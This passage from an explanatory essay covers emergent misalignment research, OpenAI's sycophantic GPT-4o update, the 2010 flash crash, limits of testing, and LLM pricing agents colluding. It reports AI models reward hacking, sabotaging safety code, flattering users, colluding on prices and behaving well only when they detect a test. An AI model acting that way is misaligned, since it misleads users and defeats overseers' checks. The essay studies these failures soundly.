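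Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour broadly without making it malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless by itself, so a filter that checked the examples one at a time would have removed none of them, but the model took on the role of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

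Grok's July update changed its instructions rather than its parameters, so these experiments do not directly explain its effects. A closer comparison is *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* by Afonin and colleagues (2025), who kept the parameters fixed and added examples of narrow bad behaviour to the text a model reads before answering. With 64 examples, between 2% and 17% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned; with 256, up to 58% were. A thread of hateful posts might work similarly, though nobody has shown this for Grok.

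### How well the findings hold up

Other groups have reproduced the effect many times, but its size depends heavily on the model and the data. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) reports the weakest result, from repeating the insecure-code experiment on nine open models with between one and 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, 0.68% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before. The increase is real, but the rate is about a thirtieth of GPT-4o's, and anyone who had begun with these smaller effects might have dismissed them as noise.

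Training on insecure code may be an ineffective way to make small models misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The low rates with code therefore do not mean that open models are safe from the problem.

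Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) partly answers a fair objection to all these studies, which is that no sensible company would train its chatbot on thousands of pieces of sabotage. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks of the kind the company used, some of which the model could pass by cheating, for example by making a test program stop early and report success. The setting was not entirely natural, because they had given the model documents describing such tricks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that no one had trained, and in one test it sabotaged code for safety research 12% of the time.

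Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. As in the security class example, an act that the instructions permit is weak evidence of the character of whoever performs it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. A chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is usually called "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

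The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how a small change of this kind can matter. Suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer's advantage is:

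0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w

At a weight of 0.25, the frank answer still scores slightly higher than the flattering one. At 0.3 the order reverses, and training then pushes the model towards flattery on every subject users raise.

OpenAI had tested the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the trial, like the clicks, mostly measured whether users were pleased, so a flattering model was bound to do well. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the test results were good, which it later called the wrong decision.

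The broad change in GPT-4o is easier to explain than the one in the insecure-code experiments. Users click on answers about every subject, so a signal based on clicks covered every subject too. Nobody intended the combined effect of the changes, but it was foreseeable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on their preferences can encourage flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the release, but had not asked the testers to look for it.

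## The 2010 flash crash: how it unfolded and what caused it

Nobody could have tested the whole system that failed on 6 May 2010, because thousands of people and programs were trading on several exchanges and each firm could see only its own part. OpenAI, by contrast, had the whole GPT-4o model and could have tested its update for flattery before releasing it. The crash left better records than Tay or Grok, since exchanges log every trade and regulators can see which accounts were involved. Economists have studied those records for years but still disagree about the cause.

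### Futures, order books and market makers

In a futures contract, two sides agree today on a price for something they will settle on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). It is settled in cash, not shares. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. The price moves in steps of 0.25 index points, called ticks. An investor who owns a lot of shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, or insurance against a fall in the market. If the market falls, the profit on the futures makes up for some of the loss on the shares.

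The exchange keeps a list of unfilled orders, called the order book. Someone who wants to sell at once gets the highest price that any waiting buyer has offered. If that buyer wants too few contracts, the rest of the sale goes to the next highest offer, and so on down the list. In early May 2010, about 500 contracts were usually waiting at the best price, according to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. If 500 are waiting at every tick (the smallest price step), a sale of 1,000 contracts uses up two ticks and lowers the price by about 0.05%. If only 20 are waiting at every tick, the same sale uses up 50 ticks and lowers the price by more than 1%. The second market has very little liquidity, which is the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price much.

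Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, who offer to buy and sell throughout the day, earn a little on each matched purchase and sale, and try not to hold much at any time. High-frequency traders often do a similar job using programs that trade very often and very fast. Some market makers in the American share markets have a duty to keep trading when prices fall, but nobody in the E-mini market had such a duty.

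The fund SPY tracks the same index as the E-mini but trades on the stock exchanges. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini, sell SPY and keep the difference. Their trades spread a large sale of E-minis across more buyers, but also carry the fall in price into the stock market.

### The afternoon of 6 May

All times here are Eastern, an hour ahead of Chicago. One version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues mistakenly puts the start of the large sale at 2:32 Central, although its calculations correctly start at 1:32 Central. Most of the timeline comes from the final report by the CFTC and SEC staffs, released on 30 September 2010 according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The economist Donald Marron quotes the final report's main findings in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

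Shares had been drifting down all day. Investors were worried about Greece's finances, and Britain was holding an election. The SEC's chair told Congress that by 2:00 p.m. the Dow was about 1.5% below the previous day's close (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*).

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge its shares. Its program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale was taking. Only two single-day sales in the previous year had been as large, and the same company had made one of them. For that sale it had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell,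 compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they reduced this holding by about 2,000, but they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, many of them with each other. Very few of the contracts were reaching anyone who wanted to keep them, and the regulators' staffs compared the trading to a game of hot potato.

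By 2:45:28 the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained in the book, less than 1% of the depth that morning. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the CME, called Stop Logic, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic is meant to prevent a cascade of triggered orders from pushing the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new starting price, much as at the beginning of the day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied, and it soon began to rise.

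Many individual shares were still falling. Some market makers had stopped buying, and the drop in prices had triggered investors' stop-loss orders, which turned into orders to sell at any price available. Sometimes the only remaining offer to buy was a "stub quote", a placeholder that a market maker posts at a price such as one cent and never expects anyone to accept. In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) repeat an account of shares in the consulting firm Accenture trading at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded for almost $100,000. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped such trades, but the programs followed their instructions "regardless of outcome".

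Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel these trades. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for $15 therefore got the share back, but one who had sold it for $20 did not. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the plunge, and the Dow ended the day 3.2% lower.

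The Dow fell less suddenly than Calo's column suggests. At 2:42 it was already 3.9% below the previous close. It then lost another 573 points, or 5.5% of its 2:42 value, in five minutes, reaching its low at 2:47, 9.2% below the previous close. The staffs' figures for the main indexes are similar, with a fall of 5–6% on top of earlier losses of more than 4%.

### How trading volume can feed a sale

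Marron summarises the staffs' explanation as positive feedback. The program's sales added to trading volume, the higher volume made the program sell faster, and the faster selling added still more volume. Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, makes the same connection in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Because high-frequency traders were passing contracts around, each contract the program sold counted towards volume many times.

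A small formula shows when such a loop settles down and when it doesn't. Let *V* be the number of contracts that everyone else would trade each minute in any case. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells changes hands *m* times, including the original sale. The volume in minute *t* is then:

v(t) = V + 0.09 × m × v(t − 1)

If 0.09 × *m* is less than 1, each round adds less volume than the one before, and the total settles at *V* / (1 − 0.09*m*). Once *m* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11 changes of hands, each round adds more than the last and volume grows without limit. The table uses a starting volume *V* of 10,000 contracts a minute.

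| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute after 10 minutes | Where volume settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 18,200 |
| 10 | 68,600 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 166,500 | Nowhere |

The program follows the same rule in every row. Anyone who tested it in a calm market, where contracts changed hands once or twice, would have seen volume rise by about 10% or 20% and had no reason to worry.

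The formula illustrates the loop but does not model the day's trading. The number of times a contract changed hands must have varied from minute to minute, and nobody knows whether it ever passed 11. The formula also leaves out prices, which fall only if buyers who want to keep the contracts fail to arrive in time. But the program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13½ minutes before the pause, or 2,600 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in roughly six and a half minutes, or about 6,200 a minute. Much of the faster selling happened while the price was recovering, so selling faster did not always push the price down, and it did less damage once buyers had returned.

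A program that sold 250 contracts a minute for five hours would not have been part of any such loop, because its speed would not have depended on what other traders did. The 9% rule's weakness was that it treated volume as a sign of liquidity. That is usually reasonable, but when traders quickly pass contracts to one another, volume rises without adding lasting buyers.

### The exchange's defence of the seller

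In a reply to the staffs published on 1 October 2010, CME Group called the sale a legitimate hedge and consistent with market practice. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. In the three and a half minutes before the bottom, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts as the market rose.

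The CME had an interest in defending a customer and its own market, but its figures are compatible with those of the staffs, who also report that the program sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45. One likely reason the program aimed for 9% of volume but ended up with less than 5% is that its target was based on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the old figure is only 4.5% of the new one. Some of its orders may also have found no buyer. The data company Nanex argued that the seller had placed only orders that waited for a buyer, which would make it harder to blame for driving the price down. A later study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed itself, found that half the orders waited for a buyer and half were orders to sell at once.

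The CME's percentages are a poor measure of the seller's influence, however, because they compare its sales with all the trading, including the hot potato. The price depends more on the gap between how many contracts long-term investors wanted to sell and how many other long-term investors wanted to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated this gap from the records of individual accounts. Between 2:32 and the pause, investors who were reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than investors who were adding to theirs bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, which was a small part of the total trading but about as large as the entire gap.

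This makes it hard to dismiss the sale as too small to matter, but prices might still have fallen without the program, because some buyers came in only when prices fell and other sellers were active too.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buying and selling accounts. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day, ended it with a position of no more than 5% of what they had traded, and stayed very close to that position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active of these accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They chose the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so an account could not drop out of the group by behaving differently on 6 May.

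The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the high-frequency traders alone never more than about 4,000. They could have absorbed a sale of 75,000, or even the gap of 34,000, only by passing contracts on to others. Accounts with larger and slower-changing positions took up most of that gap, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

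The study's best-known finding is that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices collapsed. The researchers compared changes in traders' holdings with changes in the price, second by second. On ordinary days, the high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, while market makers did the reverse. During the plunge, this relationship stayed almost exactly the same for the high-frequency traders but changed for the market makers, some of whom stopped trading altogether.

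High-frequency trading programs still contributed to the harm. Even on quiet days, they were good at taking the last few orders at a price just before it moved. They made about a third of all immediate sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 before the best buying price dropped. When there are plenty of buyers and sellers, this strategy earns a small profit at the expense of slower traders. The same strategy can do far more harm when market conditions change. On 6 May, the programs competed with the sell program for the few buyers who were left, and they sold about 2,000 contracts just as the price was falling fastest.

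The data also leave out orders that traders placed and then withdrew, because they cover only completed trades. Withdrawing buy orders is one of the main ways liquidity disappears, so the study can show that the high-frequency traders kept trading in their usual way, but not whether they kept offering to buy in their usual quantities.

Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulation to see whether hot-potato trading could cause a crash by itself. It has two high-frequency programs and one agent that represents all other traders and buys and sells at random. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks over the last two steps, a high-frequency program sells to every buyer at the best price, then offers to buy again one tick lower. The other program may do the same at the next step, so the two can push the price down step by step. For each setting, the researchers simulated 17 minutes of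 trading 100 times and counted a crash whenever the price moved more than 5% within about a minute. They then repeated the runs with the random agent slightly more likely to sell, to represent Waddell & Reed's selling.

| Share of activity from everyone else | Crashes in 100 runs | Crashes with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |

The extra selling makes crashes more common at every level, but the mix of traders matters more. When traders other than the fast programs account for 80% of activity, adding the large seller raises the number of crashes from 0 to 2. Cutting those traders' share to 50% raises it from 0 to 53, even without the large seller. These crash rates can't be taken literally, because a real market with half its activity from fast programs would not crash in half of all 17-minute periods, and the simulated programs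 lack the limits on holdings that the real ones had. The simulation supports the idea that the danger came partly from ordinary buyers leaving, which no single program controlled.

### Broken links and a five-second pause

Kirilenko and colleagues also report that David Easley and colleagues (2011) found abnormally one-sided trading in the hours before the crash. Their measure rises when most trades in a batch push in the same direction. If buyers and sellers each start 500 of 1,000 trades, the imbalance is zero, but if sellers start 900, it is 0.8. Market makers lose money in one-sided markets because they keep buying from people who turn out to be right to sell, so they have reason to withdraw. A high reading would help explain why there were so few buyers by 2:45, but not why the plunge began at 2:41 rather than at noon.

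Menkveld and Yueshen argue in their paper *The Flash Crash* that prices are more likely to collapse when arbitrage between markets breaks down. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller to buyers in other markets, and that without them the seller "only meets local buyers". When arbitrage is working, the same asset should cost about the same everywhere, so the researchers looked for the breakdown in prices. INSEAD Knowledge reports that share prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were also the first to fall.

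They call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. By their estimate, as Aldrich and colleagues report it, arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. The E-mini's steep fall had started two or three minutes earlier, so the breakdown cannot have triggered it. But it may well have made the last minute worse by cutting the seller off from buyers of SPY.

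Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the arbitrage may have broken down because many arbitrageurs reached the limits their clearing firms set on how much they could hold. During the plunge, arbitrageurs could repeatedly buy E-minis and sell SPY at an apparent profit, but they could not unwind these positions while prices moved in only one direction. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the researchers' finding that messages were still getting through between the markets when the arbitrage broke down. Until the pause, SPY orders on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey kept responding to trades in Chicago within about eight thousandths of a second.

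The usual explanation for the recovery is that the five-second pause gave buyers time to notice how far prices had fallen. The CME, which imposed the pause, agrees, and the timing is striking. But Aldrich and colleagues found that the E-mini kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. They also found that, from 2:42:45, some reports of off-exchange SPY trades were arriving late. The delay grew to 90 seconds before anyone labelled the reports as late, and for three and a half minutes the public record mixed current prices with old ones. Programs that detected the conflicting prices might reasonably have stopped trading, then returned once the conflict cleared up. If so, the pause may have helped only indirectly, or not at all.

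Aldrich and colleagues describe their idea as preliminary, and the late reports could equally have been caused by the rush. The pause still looks like the better explanation, because it interrupted the trading that had been driving the price down and the recovery began within seconds, but one event is not enough to be sure. The pause did not restore the link between the markets. For about three minutes afterwards, SPY cost noticeably more than the E-mini, and the normal relationship did not return until nearly 2:55.

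### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. The press, which had described the crash as an accident, began to describe it as one man's crime.

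Spoofing works because other traders watch the order book. Suppose Sarao sells 100 contracts at 1,100 and then places false orders to sell another 2,400 slightly above the market price. It now looks as though many people want to sell. If other traders lower their prices by one index point, Sarao can buy back the 100 contracts, make $5,000 and cancel the false orders. The risk is that somebody accepts the false orders before he cancels them. To avoid this, he used a program that placed a block of sell orders, typically five, at different prices. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so that they always stayed above the market price.

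In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted one count of wire fraud, for a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014, and one count of spoofing, for orders he placed on 10 March 2014. He agreed that he had used the program about 14 times on 6 May 2010, and that while it was running its orders made up, on average, more than 20% of the sell side of the order book. He did not admit causing the crash, and neither count required him to.

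A civil order the same month goes further. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the price of the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. The program ran that day for more than four hours and 25 minutes, with orders worth between $170 million and over $200 million. He also admitted contributing to an "extreme order book imbalance". The order then cites the staffs' preliminary findings of May 2010, written years before anyone charged him, that an imbalance between buy and sell orders had contributed to the loss of liquidity and so to the crash. The link between the imbalance and the crash therefore comes from those findings rather than from Sarao's admissions. Because he agreed to the order, no court heard evidence from both sides on whether his orders contributed to the crash.

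There are good reasons to doubt that it does. He switched the program off at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, although he had placed other false orders too. If removing $170 million of apparent selling had any effect, it should have eased the pressure on the price. Aldrich and colleagues also tested how much orders like his usually move prices, using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. Adding 2,400 contracts to the sell side, at his usual distance from the market price, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, and the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. Even if the effect had repeated every five seconds for the whole time his program was running, the total fall would have been only about 0.4%.

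This is strong evidence about ordinary days but weaker evidence about 6 May, because an average over 34 days can miss an effect that appears only when a market is close to breaking down. The 9% rule similarly looks harmless until contracts start changing hands often enough. Aldrich and colleagues accept that programs searching deep in the order book might have reacted to his orders and driven others away. But they think it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and that even if he did, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. That seems fair, since he probably only made a weak market slightly weaker.

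Sarao's sentencing in January 2020 did not settle what part his orders played in the crash, because the judge could sentence him for fraud without deciding that. Sarao had originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. The judge gave him a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*. He had already spent four months in a London jail, agreed to forfeit almost $13 million and helped prosecutors understand other cases. The newspaper reports both that his orders "may have contributed" to the crash and that, according to the authorities, they helped to start it.

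### Why this is the clearest case of an interaction

Nobody instructed a program to cause the crash. Waddell & Reed's program had instructions about how fast to sell but none about price, and the high-frequency traders' programs evidently kept their holdings small. Sarao's part was misuse, because he did want prices to move. But his method depended on small movements that he could trade on, and nothing in the plea suggests that he was hoping for a collapse. Early rumours blamed more ordinary causes, but Schapiro told Congress that investigators had found no sign of hackers and no evidence that someone had typed billions instead of millions.

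The evidence that an interaction caused the incident is stronger for the flash crash than for anything else on Calo's list. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how high-frequency programs traded on three ordinary days and during the plunge on 6 May, and found almost no difference, even though the market as a whole behaved unusually. That evidence would be weaker if the programs had malfunctioned, because an engineer could then have blamed the fault. Nobody outside Microsoft could compare Tay's behaviour in this way, and the Amsterdam bot's threat was mostly chance. In an article about Sarao's arrest, Nautilus compared modern markets to a nuclear power plant and noted that firms like Waddell & Reed make many similar trades every year without trouble. Sales as large as this one were rare, but Waddell & Reed had completed one before.

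Waddell & Reed could have tested its program on the records of an earlier day, as firms often do, but it would probably have learned nothing. Recorded volume stays the same whatever the program does, so the loop can't appear. A useful test would have needed simulated traders who responded to the sales, including some who passed contracts on and some who left. Aldrich and colleagues built such a simulation with three agents, although they had no access to the programs that firms were using. A test like this could have shown that selling in proportion to volume is dangerous when few of the buyers want to keep what they buy, though it couldn't have predicted the time of the crash or its depth.

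Any experienced trader would have predicted that a very large, very fast sale in a nervous market would push prices down. The CME had expected something of the kind too, since it had already built a mechanism to interrupt cascades. The one-cent trades were harder to foresee because they required stop-loss orders, absent market makers and stub quotes all at once, though each of these was public knowledge.

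Waddell & Reed could have taken a simple precaution without foreseeing any of the details. An instruction to stop selling if the price fell 2% below its starting point would have halted the program partway through the plunge. On a day when shares fall and stay down, such a limit leaves the investor only partly hedged, but the company had accepted some delay the last time it made a sale of this size.

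## Why such behaviour is hard to anticipate

Explanations of why software surprises its makers often leave out simple precautions, such as a price limit, and begin with why prediction fails. The five common arguments that prediction fails vary greatly in strength. The mathematical argument probably matters least, although it sounds the most conclusive.

### No checker for every program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Rice's theorem (1953) is broader, ruling out any general method for deciding whether a program has a given property, as long as the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. "Never posts a threat" is such a property. The theorem does not cover facts about how a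 program is written, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out, so it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a program's length.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give an informal version of the proof for AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose that a checker could read any bot's code and always determine correctly whether the bot will ever post a threat. A programmer could then build a bot that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the bot's own code. If the verdict is "safe", the bot posts a threat, and if it is "unsafe", the bot posts only weather forecasts. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every bot.

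Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs to check every possible program. Developers can build a system from parts they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that keep the proof valid. If a bot's last step discards any sentence containing the word *kill*, the bot will never post that word, whatever the rest of its code does. Engineers have to plan for this early. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is practical only for systems designed for it.

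Real computers also have limited memory, and many neural networks take an input of fixed length and always finish running, so a developer could in principle test every input. In practice there are too many, since a 140-character tweet made from 128 possible symbols can take about 10²⁹⁵ forms.

A word filter lets through threats that use words not on its list. Stopping every threat would require a rule that recognises them all, and Melo and colleagues regard writing such rules as the main practical difficulty. A guarantee about single replies can also fail when a developer runs the model in a loop and lets it act on its own results, as OpenClaw does.

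The theorem rules out a universal checker, so developers must either design systems that can be verified or rely on tests. But it does not show that any particular system was unpredictable. For example, Microsoft could have found out how Tay responded to "repeat after me" without solving the halting problem.

### Rare failures and clean tests

Tests have limits of their own. Suppose that each conversation with a chatbot goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

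(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. At that rate, about 96 of the roughly 96,000 tweets that Tay posted would be bad.

The bound is pessimistic, but a more ordinary case is also worrying. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will find no bad tweets, and the bot will then post about ten in public. A developer would need 288,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one bad tweet in 96,000.

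Software that controls aircraft must be so reliable that testing whether it meets the requirement would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. A system that just meets it will fail about once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

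Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on only 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the reliability requirement for aircraft, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A chatbot is easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli concede that a slow system's reliability can be measured if tests run much faster than real use. For example, if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could demonstrate the reliability required of a flight computer. A chatbot's developer can test thousands of copies at once and rarely needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The main expense is paying people to judge the answers.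 At five seconds each, one person could judge 288,000 answers in 400 hours, which a large company can easily afford.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing, though Tay's were too common for that to be much of an excuse. In a service with 300 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in ten million still produces 30 failures daily. One person would need about 20 working years to read enough clean answers to rule out that rate. A second model could do the reading, but then the developer would need to know how often that model misses a threat. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

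### Sound parts in an unsound whole

More testing of the same program won't help if the problem comes from what it is connected to. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the accident combined four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four by itself. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

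Perrow argues that accidents like this are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over a sick lecturer's class, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be very rare. The entry doesn't count Chernobyl and Bhopal as normal accidents because people there made large, avoidable mistakes.

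The entry suggests that global financial markets might be added to the list of risky systems, and the flash crash had both features. But Perrow was mainly concerned with failures that combine. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts can also interact unsafely when none of them has failed, which better describes the crash and the case of the two booksellers.

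AI agents make such interactions more likely. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. Errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound across a network. Many agents that look independent may also run on the same few models and all act the same way at once. Hammond and colleagues list three ways groups of agents can fail, and researchers have studied one of them, collusion, in careful experiments.

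Sellers can collude without a secret agreement. Suppose two shops charge a high price and each earns $10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day, but the rival then cuts its price too and both earn $6 a day from then on. The undercutter is ahead after two days, with $21 instead of $20, but behind after three, with $27 instead of $30. A program told to maximise long-run profit may therefore keep the price high, and the rival's program may do the same, although nobody told either of them to cooperate.

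Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pairs of pricing agents based on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices for competing products, then received both prices and their own sales and profit. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through prices.

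They ran 21 sessions with each of two versions of the instructions. Both led to prices above the competitive level, the price at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes another experiment, in which agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them.

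*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against reading too much into these results. The experiments used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how alike the sellers were. "Patient" agents were instructed to care about future profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
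| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Real sellers differ in all these ways, so collusion may be much weaker outside the laboratory. Yet pairing a large model with a smaller one barely reduced collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Hammond and colleagues cite some evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations that linked pricing algorithms to margins 9% higher in places with more than one station. According to Keppo and colleagues, later work on the same market found an increase only where all local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

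Small differences in how a company sets up its agent can also determine the result, and an auditor who looked only at the prompt and the model would miss them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the sales and simpler learning programs usually drive prices down close to cost. Agents that set a new price every round and could read the full history of their rivals' prices kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

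Dulac and colleagues think that Perrow is too pessimistic about interactions. Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which makes a system more complicated. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts, and they don't have to foresee every accident. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink.

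This is a good reply to the claim that such accidents are unavoidable, but it doesn't make tests of single components any more informative.

### Users who look for failures

The 3/n bound assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Hostile users break that assumption because they choose their inputs to cause a failure.

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 triggers an embarrassing reply. A company that makes 3,000 attempts in testing has about a 3% chance of finding the problem. If 4,000 users each make 50 attempts, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 86%. These figures treat the attempts as random, but people hunting for a failure learn from near misses and do better. The first person to succeed can also publish the method, as someone did with Tay's repeat command. Others can then trigger the failure whenever they want, so the original rate no longer predicts how often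 it will happen.

Conditions can change without anyone intending harm. Machine-learning systems often do worse in situations unlike those they learned from, and Hammond and colleagues point out that other agents are a major source of such changes because they keep adapting. An agent that has practised negotiating against too few kinds of opponent may be badly overconfident against a new one. Some recent models can also tell when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

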